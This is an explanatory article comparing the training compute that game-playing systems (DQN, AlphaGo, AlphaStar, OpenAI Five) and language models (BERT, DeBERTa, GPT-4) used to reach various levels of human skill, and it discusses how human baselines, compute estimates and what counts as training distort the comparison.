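# Does reaching human level take more training compute in games than in language tasks?

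## What is being compared, and what does "human level" mean in each domain?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce a trained AI model. Researchers have used very different amounts of it to build systems that match people at board games, video games and narrow language tasks, such as finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. It is an open question whether games need more compute than language tasks to reach the same human standard. The difference might instead come from what people count as training, each laboratory's budget, or when it did the work.

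Forecasters ask this question because they have to use existing systems to estimate how much compute it would take to train general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Suppose that human-level play at some game took 1,000 times as much compute as human-level reading comprehension. A forecaster who started from the game would get an estimate 1,000 times higher than one who started from reading, and would need a reason to think that general AI resembles one more than the other. If both took the same amount of compute, the choice would hardly matter.

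### Training on text and training by self-play

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP here always means a count of operations, not the FLOP per second that chip makers use to quote speeds. Training compute is the FLOP used to make a model, and inference compute is the FLOP the finished model uses each time someone runs it. A Go program that searches many possible continuations before every move uses a lot of inference compute, and some of its strength comes from that search. A language model that marks an answer in a paragraph needs little more than one pass over the text. Training compute therefore accounts for less of the Go program's performance than of the language model's.

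Language models also learn differently from game-playing systems. Developers collect text that people have already written and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts a hidden token, often the next one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real token, adjusts the model slightly, and repeats the process billions of times. This broad first stage is called pretraining. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then adapts the model to one task with a much smaller set of examples. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report that the language systems making rapid progress at the time had this combination in common.

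A game system usually learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a reward such as a score or a win. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning for games with opponents, the system generates its own training data by playing against itself, and every move requires running the network at least once. In the simplest form, the only feedback on all the moves in a game is the final result. The algorithm makes the winner's moves more likely, and the improved version plays the next batch of games. A model trained to predict text doesn't have to generate its data or wait long for feedback. An advantage of self-play is that the supply of games never runs out and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

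### Two ways to estimate training compute

Many compute figures come from one public database, run by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. The database covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Developers often don't report a model's training compute, and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the database, describes two main ways to estimate it.

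One is to count operations from the size of the model and the amount of data. A neural network consists largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. When a language model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, this gives

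training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token counts again each time the model passes over it.

The original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most later language models follow, trained on 7.5 × 10⁹ tokens, in 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. It has about 2.1 × 10⁸ parameters, but about 6 × 10⁷ of them are used only to look up the entry for a word, which requires no arithmetic. At 6 FLOP per token for each of the remaining 1.5 × 10⁸ parameters, training took roughly 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's more careful layer-by-layer count gives 6.97 × 10¹⁸.

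The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of a chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that took about 2,500 days of chip time on V100s. At a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50%, it would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Because this method involves such guesswork, Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can.

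Epoch AI also infers the compute of some models from their benchmark scores when developers don't disclose it. Those estimates are no use for comparing domains, because Epoch AI makes them by assuming the link between compute and performance that the comparison is meant to measure. Epoch AI advises against using them in that kind of analysis.

Each figure in the database has a confidence label that gives its 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 30. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports. The ratio between two estimates is less certain than either estimate, because both can be wrong. If their errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 5 for two "confident" estimates, about 26 for two "likely" ones, and well over 100 for two "speculative"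 ones. A tenfold gap between a game system and a language system is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless both runs are well documented.

### Human level in games

Skill seems easy to measure in games because they have winners or scores. Deciding which human to compare with is harder.

In 2015 DeepMind presented the deep Q-network, an agent that learned 49 Atari video games from nothing but the pixels on the screen and the score. Its developers reported a level comparable to that of a professional human games tester. Later researchers adopted the tester as their yardstick and put each agent on a scale where a player who acts at random gets 0% and the tester gets 100%:

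human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

"Professional" describes the tester's job and is little guide to how the tester would rank among keen players. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the tester a "beginner" baseline. They put the registered world records for 58 games on the same scale, and the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, a strong agent that improves on the deep Q-network, had a median score of 200% measured against the tester, or twice human level, but 4.2% measured against the records. It beat the record in only two games.

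Comparing an agent with world records is a little unfair to the agent. A record is the best run anyone has registered, sometimes after hours of play, whereas researchers normally report an agent's average score and often stop it after 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and then removed the time limit, its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also argues that world records represent human level better than the usual baseline does. Records are too high a standard if "human level" means typical performance, since almost nobody plays that well. However, an agent can outscore the tester on every game and still score far below the best human players.

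Human level is easier to define exactly in Go because players have public ranks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes a ladder that starts at 30 kyu for beginners and counts down through the kyu ranks, then rises through the amateur dan ranks to 7 dan and the professional ranks to 9 dan. The first Go program dates from 1968. Programs had passed human beginners by 1987 at the latest, although the early evidence is poor because programs rarely entered tournaments. They took another thirty years to reach the top of the ladder.

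Grace dates superhuman Go to 2017. In May of that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, but three games are too few to establish who is stronger. In October, DeepMind described a new version, trained only by self-play, that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Under the Elo rating system, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often each wins, the new version's odds against Ke Jie are its odds against the May version (89 to 11) multiplied by the May version's odds against him. The new version would therefore be the favourite against Ke Jie as long as the May version could beat him in more than 11% of games, which is a modest assumption given that it had just won their match.

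Grace's study belongs to a series by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, on how long programs take to cross the range between weak and strong human performance. AI Impacts (2020) found that going from beginner to superhuman level in English draughts also took more than 30 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), which ranks people and programs by who beats whom, puts the step from beginner to high professional level at about 21 years. Image classification was much faster, taking three years to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, a standard test in which programs label photographs. These are calendar years, and they reflect both growth in compute and better algorithms, so they can't be converted into a compute ratio. The tops of the ranges also differ, since a trained labeller of photographs is not the equivalent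 of a world champion. Even so, "human level" at Go covers a range that took programmers three decades to cross, and anyone making a claim about compute has to specify a point within it.

### Human level in language tasks

Reading has no player rankings or champions to compare a model with, so the people who build a language benchmark usually pay crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, to answer some of the questions. They call the result "human performance".

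SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gathered at least three answers to each test question from crowdworkers, whom they paid $9 an hour and advised to answer five questions every two minutes. To get a human score, they marked the second answer to each question against the others. People scored 77.0% on exact match, the share of answers that are identical to a reference answer apart from punctuation and articles. They scored 86.8% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words by taking the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the given answer is in the reference) and recall (how much of the reference is in the given answer).

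Most of the human "errors" came from optional words. For example, one person marks "monsoon trough" and another marks "movement of the monsoon trough". Not counting "the", the shorter answer contains two of the four words in the reference answer, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Exact match is zero, although both people understood the text. The 77% exact-match score therefore largely measures how often two people choose the same words to mark. Unlike a crowdworker seeing the task for the first time, a model trained on more than 87,000 examples can learn which optional words annotators tend to include.

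The human score on the same benchmark has also changed. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) lists it as 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1, and notes that the 2016 method probably underestimated people because it tested only one answer. A system with 80% exact match would be above human level by the 2016 figure but below it by the 2018 one. For SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that have no answer in the paragraph, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote. This gave human scores of 86.9% exact match and 89.5% F1.

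SuperGLUE is a set of eight language tasks, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and working out who a pronoun refers to. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, and left out any that need specialist knowledge. The average human score is 89.8, but it combines results from quite different procedures. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) compared these procedures in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

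| Task | Who answered | How their answers became a score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? (WiC) | A few annotators, not dictionary experts | Average of individual scores | 80.0 |
| Which answers to a question about a paragraph are true? (MultiRC) | Four native speakers | Majority vote | 81.8 (F1) |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | Crowdworkers who passed a short test | Majority vote of five | 93.6 |
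| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | Crowdworkers at or above the median in a practice round | Majority vote of five | 89.0 |
| Which of two events is the cause or effect? (COPA) | As for BoolQ | Majority vote of five | 100.0 |

The sentence-inference figure comes from the project that set the human baseline for GLUE, the easier benchmark that SuperGLUE replaced. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports that each worker first did 20 practice examples and had to get 65% right to continue. The pass mark was deliberately low because workers could look up the answers and change their own.

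A majority vote sets a higher bar than a single person. If five people each get a yes-or-no question right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Real people tend to miss the same questions, so the gain is smaller, but the SuperGLUE baseline is still closer to the score of a small committee than to that of an average reader. Other features of the procedure lower the baseline. Declerck and colleagues point to low pay, which was $3.60 an hour on one task, to errors in the answer keys, and to the fact that people answered only a sample of the questions given to the models. For several tasks the sample was 100 questions, which gives a score of 89% a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The best systems in their comparison scored about 92 on the yes-or-no questions, against 89 for people, so their lead is within that margin.

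### Skill bands for both domains

If percentiles are used to put Go and reading on one scale, the results depend on which people are counted. Two papers from 2024 summarise a popular scheme called levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), but they describe the comparison group differently. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, the levels start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and AlphaGo is at the 99th-percentile level, "virtuoso". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* gives the levels as shares of people that a system outperforms, without limiting them to skilled adults, and rates AlphaGo "superhuman". This difference matters a lot in Go because most people do not play it. A program that had barely learned the rules could outperform half of humanity and still lose to everyone at a local Go club.

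Two proposals specify which people AI should be compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the world population. It gives each test question a difficulty level of −log(p), where p is the share of people who would answer it correctly. With base-10 logarithms, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. This scale is sensible for reading and reasoning, which most adults practise, but for Go it would mostly measure how few people have taken up the game.

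Bands that depend on practice get around this problem, at the price of some vagueness.

| Skill band | Who is in it | In games | In language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Someone who knows the rules and little else | Go players around 30 kyu | Rarely a benchmark standard |
| Average adult | Someone with ordinary, unpaid practice | Casual players | The crowdworkers of SQuAD and SuperGLUE |
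| Trained expert | Someone with years of serious training | Professional Go and StarCraft players | Specialists answering questions in their own field |
| World champion | The best few people alive | Ke Jie in 2017; holders of Atari records | No equivalent for reading a paragraph |

The Atari tester falls somewhere between the average adult and the trained expert, probably closer to the average adult given the world records. For language, measuring expert level requires harder tests than SQuAD. Romero and colleagues cite GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which specialists average about 70%. Even comparisons within one band are approximate, because the amount of practice differs between domains. An ordinary adult has read almost every day for decades, while a casual Go player has practised far less.

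### Three conditions for a fair comparison

A compute comparison between a game and a language task needs both systems to be at the same level of human skill. Comparing AlphaGo with a model that passed the SQuAD human baseline sets the compute needed to beat a world champion against the compute needed to match a hurried crowdworker. A better figure would be the compute a Go program had used by the time it played like a casual club member, but developers usually report the total for the full training run.

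The systems should also be about equally narrow. A Go program plays one game, and a model fine-tuned for SQuAD answers one type of question, although its pretraining can serve many other tasks. A general chatbot can answer the same questions, but most of its training went into other abilities, so counting all of its training compute would greatly overstate how much reading comprehension needs.

Finally, the systems should date from about the same time. Algorithmic progress steadily lowers the compute needed to reach a fixed level, so the later system has an advantage unrelated to its domain. Few pairs of systems meet all three conditions. The skill band is usually the first condition to fail, because game developers tried to beat champions in their most famous runs, while the builders of language models compared theirs with crowdworkers.

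## How much compute did the first human-level systems use?

The table below gives the training compute of well-known systems that were the first, or among the first, to reach a given skill band in a game or a language task. The FLOP figures come from the version of Epoch AI's table of notable models whose latest entry is from September 2025. The version matters because Epoch AI has changed some figures for game systems by a factor of more than 100. Even the figures it labels most confident may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, so the smallest uncertainty in the last column is "3 or more".

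| Skill band | System | Year | Standard reached | Training FLOP | Uncertainty (factor either way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult, games | DQN | 2013 | Outscored a human player in 3 of 7 Atari games | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3 or more |
| Average adult, language | BERT-Large | 2018 | Passed the human baseline on SQuAD | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 3 or more |
| Average adult, language | DeBERTa | 2021 | Passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE | 2.6 × 10²² | 3 or more |
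| Trained expert, games | TD-Gammon | 1992 | Lost narrowly to leading backgammon players | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 3 or more |
| Trained expert, games | AlphaGo (first version) | 2015 | Beat Fan Hui, a Go professional, 5–0 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 3 or more |
| Trained expert, games | AlphaStar | 2019 | Ranked above 99.8% of online StarCraft II players | 1.1 × 10²³ | Disputed |
| Trained expert, games | DeepNash | 2022 | Won 84% of games against expert Stratego players | No figure | – |
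| Trained expert, language | Microsoft's Chinese–English system | 2018 | Matched professional translators on news sentences | No figure | – |
| Trained expert, language | GPT-4 | 2023 | Scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | About 30 |
| World champion, games | AlphaGo (second version) | 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol at Go, 4–1 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3 or more |
| World champion, games | AlphaGo Master | 2017 | Beat Ke Jie at Go, 3–0 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | Over 100 (earlier estimate above 10²³) |
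| World champion, games | AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Won 89 of 100 Go games against AlphaGo Master | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | Over 100 (earlier estimate above 10²³) |
| World champion, games | AlphaZero | 2017 | Beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | Disputed |
| World champion, games | Pluribus | 2019 | Beat elite professionals at six-player poker | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3 or more |
| World champion, games | OpenAI Five | 2019 | Beat the Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 | 6.7 × 10²² | 3 or more |

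### What the systems achieved

TD-Gammon is a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained by self-play. Later versions trained on more games than the 1992 one and came close to the best players in the world. The DQN in the table is DeepMind's first deep Q-network, which came before the 49-game agent of 2015. The average-adult band fits it better because the human player DeepMind called an expert had practised each game for only about two hours. Epoch AI has no compute figure for the 2015 agent, which had a larger network and trained for longer.

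AlphaZero applied almost the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Most of Deep Blue's strength came from examining up to 200 million positions a second and from rules that people had written, and the database has no training compute figure for it.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five play video games in which opponents act in real time and see only part of the map. AlphaStar, from DeepMind, reached Grandmaster, the top league of online StarCraft II. OpenAI Five controlled a team of five in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Pluribus, a poker system from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, took little compute to train, largely because its developers simplified the game and didn't use a large neural network. DeepNash, also from DeepMind,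 plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces.

After fine-tuning, a single copy of Google's pretrained model BERT-Large scored 85.1% exact match and 91.8% F1 on SQuAD, against 82.3% and 91.2% for people. Systems from Microsoft and Alibaba had already passed the human exact-match score in January 2018, but the database has no compute figures for them. BERT-Large is therefore the earliest system with known training compute to reach human level on SQuAD, and the actual first may have used much less. On SuperGLUE, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9 as a single model, 0.1 points above the human average.

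The two language results in the trained-expert band are harder to classify. Microsoft asked bilingual judges to rate English translations of Chinese news, and the judges scored its system's sentences about as highly as those of professional translators. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a simulated version of the exam that US law graduates take before they can practise, and it scored in the top 10%. Most test takers are new graduates, so this score does not show that GPT-4 matches experienced lawyers.

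### Comparing games and language within each band

In the average-adult band, language appears to take far more compute than games. BERT-Large used 100,000 times as much compute as DQN, and DeBERTa used more than 9 million times as much. The two language models differ by a factor of about 90, and their median is 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. (For an even number of systems, the medians here are geometric means of the middle two, which suits figures spread over many orders of magnitude.) The games figure comes from a single system, the 2013 DQN, which outscored its human player in fewer than half the games it tried. But if the stronger 2015 agent had taken 100 times as much compute as the 2013 one, BERT-Large would still have used 1,000 times as much as the 2015 agent.

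Much of that gap arises because BERT-Large appeared almost five years after DQN. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, a typical system from BERT-Large's time would have used about 1,000 times as much compute as one from DQN's time, whatever the task. Part of the remaining factor of about 100 comes from broad pretraining that BERT-Large could use for many other tasks.

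Three game systems in the trained-expert band have training compute figures. Their median is 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but AlphaStar used about 6 billion times as much compute as TD-Gammon, so the median doesn't represent either system well. GPT-4 is the only language system in the band with a figure, which is roughly 55,000 times the median for games. It is also much more general than the game systems.

GPT-4 used about 190 times as much training compute as AlphaStar and came out 3.4 years later. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 240-fold over 3.4 years. That growth is enough to explain the whole gap, even if StarCraft and the bar exam need the same amount of compute.

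The world-champion band has six game systems and no language systems. Their median training compute is 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and OpenAI Five used about a million times as much as Pluribus. Four of the six come from DeepMind's series of Go programs, which share methods, hardware and staff, so the band effectively contains three cases: Go, poker and Dota 2.

Games appear to take more compute only in comparisons across different bands of human skill. OpenAI Five used about 240 times as much compute as BERT-Large, and AlphaStar used about 390 times as much, but the game systems were measured against champions and Grandmasters, while BERT-Large was measured against crowdworkers. The ratios also depend on the choice of language test. They fall to 2.6 and 4.2 when DeBERTa replaces BERT-Large, and differences that small are within the combined error of two compute estimates, even when both are rated "confident".

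Comparing a single median for each domain, without the bands, is too unreliable to support a claim about the two domains. The median is 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the ten game systems and 2.6 × 10²² for the three language models, or about 70 times as much, but removing GPT-4 cuts the ratio to between 7 and 8. The game systems also differ from each other by a factor of billions.

Google published T5-11B, a large pretrained language model, in October 2019, a week before DeepMind published AlphaStar, so comparing the two nearly removes the difference in dates. T5-11B scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, just below the human 89.8, after 3.3 × 10²² FLOP of training. AlphaStar used 3.3 times as much. Both developers belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and used Google's chips. The two totals are more likely to be close because both teams spent roughly what Alphabet would pay for a flagship run that year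 than because Grandmaster-level StarCraft and crowdworker-level reading need almost the same compute.

### The first runs above 10²³ FLOP

The figures for Go affect every comparison involving champions, and they have changed greatly. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an Epoch AI report, lists 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The first two were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017, and each used over ten times as much compute as any model before them. The next was Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020. No other game system is on the list. Of the 81, 69 were language models and another five combined language with images.

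The later table puts AlphaGo Master almost 300 times below the 10²³ threshold and AlphaGo Zero about 150 times below it. AlphaStar, which was not in the 2024 list, is now just above the threshold and would be the first system to cross it, three months before Meena. The lower figure for AlphaGo Zero appears to count only the updates to its network, not the computation that produced its self-play games. The disputes over the figures for AlphaZero and AlphaStar also concern what to count.

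The choice of compute estimates can change the conclusion. If AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each used at least 10²³ FLOP, the median for the world-champion band rises from 4.7 × 10²⁰ to about 1.1 × 10²², more than 20 times higher. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With the figures in the later table, GPT-3 took almost 480 times as much. A reader could conclude from the older figures that mastering Go takes about as much compute as gaining a broad command of English, and from the later ones that it takes far less.

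Rahman and colleagues also found that game systems of this size stopped appearing, and in the later table, no game system after AlphaStar with known training compute reached 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI Five came closest, with 6.7 × 10²² in December 2019. The largest since then were two DeepMind projects from 2021. Student of Games, which plays both board games and poker, used 3.7 × 10²², and GOAT, an agent for a large family of simulated 3D games, used 2.4 × 10²². Training compute for language models kept growing. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 4,500 times as much as AlphaStar.

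Cost alone can't explain why the game runs stopped. Rahman and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2023 a run of 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a large company could easily afford for a research project. But programs had already beaten the best players at the most famous games, so a larger run would have brought little more prestige. Language models, meanwhile, were becoming products that people paid for, and each larger model could do things the previous one couldn't. The 4,500-fold difference between Grok 4 and AlphaStar therefore reflects what companies wanted to build, and it doesn't show how much compute reading needs compared with StarCraft.

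### Thirteen game systems and no consistent trend

Sevilla and colleagues compared the domains more systematically. They collected 123 milestone systems and fitted a line for each domain through the logarithm of training compute against publication date. Their results for 2009 to 2022 were:

| Domain | Systems | Fitted compute, start to end (FLOP) | Growth in orders of magnitude a year (95% interval) |
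|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 13 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²³ | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Language | 36 | 1 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²³ | 0.7 (0.6 to 1.0) |
| Vision | 25 | 6 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10²¹ | 0.6 (0.5 to 0.7) |

Language and vision systems followed fairly steady trends, while the game systems were, in the paper's words, "all over the place". The best-fitting line for games climbs slightly faster than the one for language, but the interval for its slope starts at zero, so the data are compatible with no growth.

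Sevilla and colleagues offer three possible reasons. They had few game systems, different games may in effect be different domains with their own scaling laws, and developers may not have advanced games as systematically as language and vision. They add that the sample mixes very large corporate projects with much smaller ones. All three reasons are plausible. The sample has thirteen game systems over more than a decade, or about one a year. Pluribus and OpenAI Five both date from 2019 but differ a million-fold in training compute, so treating poker and Dota 2 as one domain makes little sense. The large game runs also stopped after 2019, just as language runs began to grow rapidly.

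The fitted range for games runs from the fitted line's value at the start of the period to its value at the end. It is not the range of compute that human-level play requires, and individual systems can lie well outside it. The line also doesn't account for how well a system plays, so a program that barely beats a novice counts the same as one that beats a champion.

The sample is also biased towards game systems that used a lot of compute. Before fitting their lines, Sevilla and colleagues removed systems whose compute was more than two standard deviations below that of others from about the same date. Many of these came from what they call relatively novel domains, and all three of their examples are games: poker, the card game Hanabi, and hide-and-seek. Removing them was reasonable in a study of how the largest training runs grow, but a comparison between domains loses some of the best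 evidence that a game system can be trained with little compute.

The lines for games and language start within a factor of four of each other and end at the same value, so on average, a notable game system and a notable language system from the same year used similar amounts of compute. The researchers didn't match the systems by skill, so the comparison is better evidence of how much compute developers used than of how much the tasks needed.

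### Compute spent and compute required

The compute used in a complete training run that reaches human level is only an upper limit on the minimum needed to reach that level with the methods of the time. Half as much, or a hundredth, might also have been enough.

If we call the ratio of spent to required compute the overspend, which can't be less than 1, then

ratio of compute spent (game ÷ language) = ratio of compute required × (overspend on the game ÷ overspend on the language task)

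AlphaStar used about 390 times as much compute as BERT-Large. If both used more compute than necessary by the same factor, StarCraft at AlphaStar's level would require 390 times as much as SQuAD. If AlphaStar's factor were 390 times larger than BERT-Large's, the two tasks would require the same amount. A forecaster can't tell these cases apart from the published totals alone, and needs other evidence about how much of the compute was unnecessary.

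OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, trained for ten months, during which its developers repeatedly changed the network and adapted it to new versions of the game. They then trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. According to Epoch AI, Rerun took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of the original's total. It won more than 98% of its games against the original. OpenAI Five therefore used at least five times as much compute as the final design needed to reach the same level, and probably more, because Rerun ended up much stronger.

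Developers also keep training after a system has reached human level. DeepMind trained a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, and within 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The full version trained for 40 days. DeepMind wanted to know how strong the program could become, so it did not stop at human level. Later developers needed less compute than DeepMind. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Eric Jang credited the open-source program KataGo with a 40-fold cut in the compute needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch.

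The language figures also include more compute than the task needed. BiDAF, a 2016 reading model without BERT's broad pretraining, took 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, 80 times less than BERT-Large, but fell short of the human baseline on SQuAD. The two systems that passed the exact-match baseline in January 2018 were recurrent networks, an older design that BiDAF also used. If their training compute was closer to BiDAF's than to BERT-Large's, passing that baseline at the time took well under the 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP used for BERT-Large.

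Near misses are also unreliable as lower limits. T5-11B missed the SuperGLUE baseline with 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and within 15 months DeBERTa passed it with 2.6 × 10²². Comparisons within one family of models are a little safer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, used about an eighth of GPT-4's compute, according to estimates in Epoch AI's table, and scored around the bottom 10% on the simulated bar exam. This suggests that OpenAI's general models crossed the middle of the human range between those two amounts of compute, but it doesn't show how much a model trained only on law would need.

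Even the upper limit holds only if the figure covers all the computation that training needed. AlphaGo Zero got all its training games from self-play, so if the 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP figure leaves out self-play, that amount would not have been enough to train it. Sevilla and colleagues also record only the final training run. Laboratories often train a system many times to find good settings, and papers rarely report how much compute this takes. The figures therefore describe the compute needed to repeat a success with known settings. The first success took more, by an amount that probably varies a lot between projects.

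### How budgets shaped the sample

Sevilla and colleagues date the start of very large training runs to AlphaGo in late 2015. From then on, some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the compute expected from the existing trend. The paper presents AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 as possible "flagship" projects, whose developers may have had different reasons for spending than ordinary research groups. It cites very rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The publicity around the game systems might have justified the expense, while OpenAI could hope to recover GPT-3's cost by selling access to it.

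Public matches also give a laboratory an incentive to train for longer than necessary. A team that has challenged a champion will want a comfortable margin, and would rather pay for extra computing time than risk a narrow, embarrassing defeat. A team with a reading model can publish as soon as its score is a tenth of a point above the human baseline. This difference probably inflates the compute figures for champion-level game systems compared with those for SQuAD and SuperGLUE.

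From 2020 the bias is mostly in the opposite direction, overstating the compute that language tasks need relative to games. Companies built large language models to handle many kinds of requests, and tests such as the bar exam came afterwards. The training compute listed for a single exam result therefore covers all of the model's other abilities too. No company had a similar reason to build a game system on that scale.

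The rules for inclusion reinforce the bias towards expensive systems. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists the criteria that Epoch AI uses, any one of which is enough: an improvement on the state of the art, many citations, over a million monthly users, historical significance, or a training cost of over a million dollars. A competent Go program that a student trained on one graphics card would probably meet none of them, although it would be better evidence of how much compute Go requires than another champion program would be. The user threshold also favours language models, since few people use a research program that plays StarCraft.

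The sample is distorted further because there are no compute estimates for DeepNash, the 2015 Atari agent, Microsoft's translation system or the first systems to pass the SQuAD exact-match baseline. Several of these would have filled gaps in the middle of the table, where a fair comparison between games and language is most likely. With so few cases in each band, even two or three more could change which domain appears to need more compute.

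Budgets also limit which tasks appear in the table. A system is included only if its developer could afford enough compute to reach human level, so the compute used for each success falls between what the task required and the largest budget available at the time. In 2019 that budget was around 10²³ FLOP. No laboratory could have reached human level on a game or language task that needed 10²⁴ FLOP, so both would be missing from the 2019 results, however large the difference between the two domains really was.

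## How much of the difference comes from what is counted as training?

A self-play system uses compute to generate every game it learns from, while a language model learns from existing text, and nobody counts the writing of that text as compute. A Go program's training compute can therefore be hundreds of times higher in one list than in another, depending on whether the total includes generating the games.

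### What AlphaZero's games cost

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives enough detail to separate the compute used to generate games from the compute used to learn from them. AlphaZero chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. A neural network evaluates that position once, estimating the likely result and the best next moves. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. The network then learned to predict the result of the game and the moves rated highly by the search.

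DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, to play the games and only 64 newer ones to update the network. The paper's timings imply that chess games averaged about 92 moves. Each search took 40 milliseconds, so if each of the 5,000 chips ran one search at a time, they could make about 4 billion moves in the nine hours of training, which covered 44 million games. People often assume longer self-play games of about 200 moves, which gives 7 × 10¹² network evaluations for chess (44 million games × 200 moves × 800 evaluations per move).

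The network learned from 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 × 10⁹ positions in total. Learning from a position takes about as much compute as three evaluations, so learning took the equivalent of 8.6 × 10⁹ evaluations in each game.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time per search | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
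| Implied moves per game | 92 | 113 | 146 |
| Network evaluations in self-play | 3.2 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| Self-play compute ÷ learning compute | 380 | 250 | 280 |

At 200 moves a game, the chess ratio would be about 820. All these ratios are slightly too high, because the network doesn't need to evaluate a simulation that reaches the end of a game. Even so, generating the games took more than 99% of the arithmetic.

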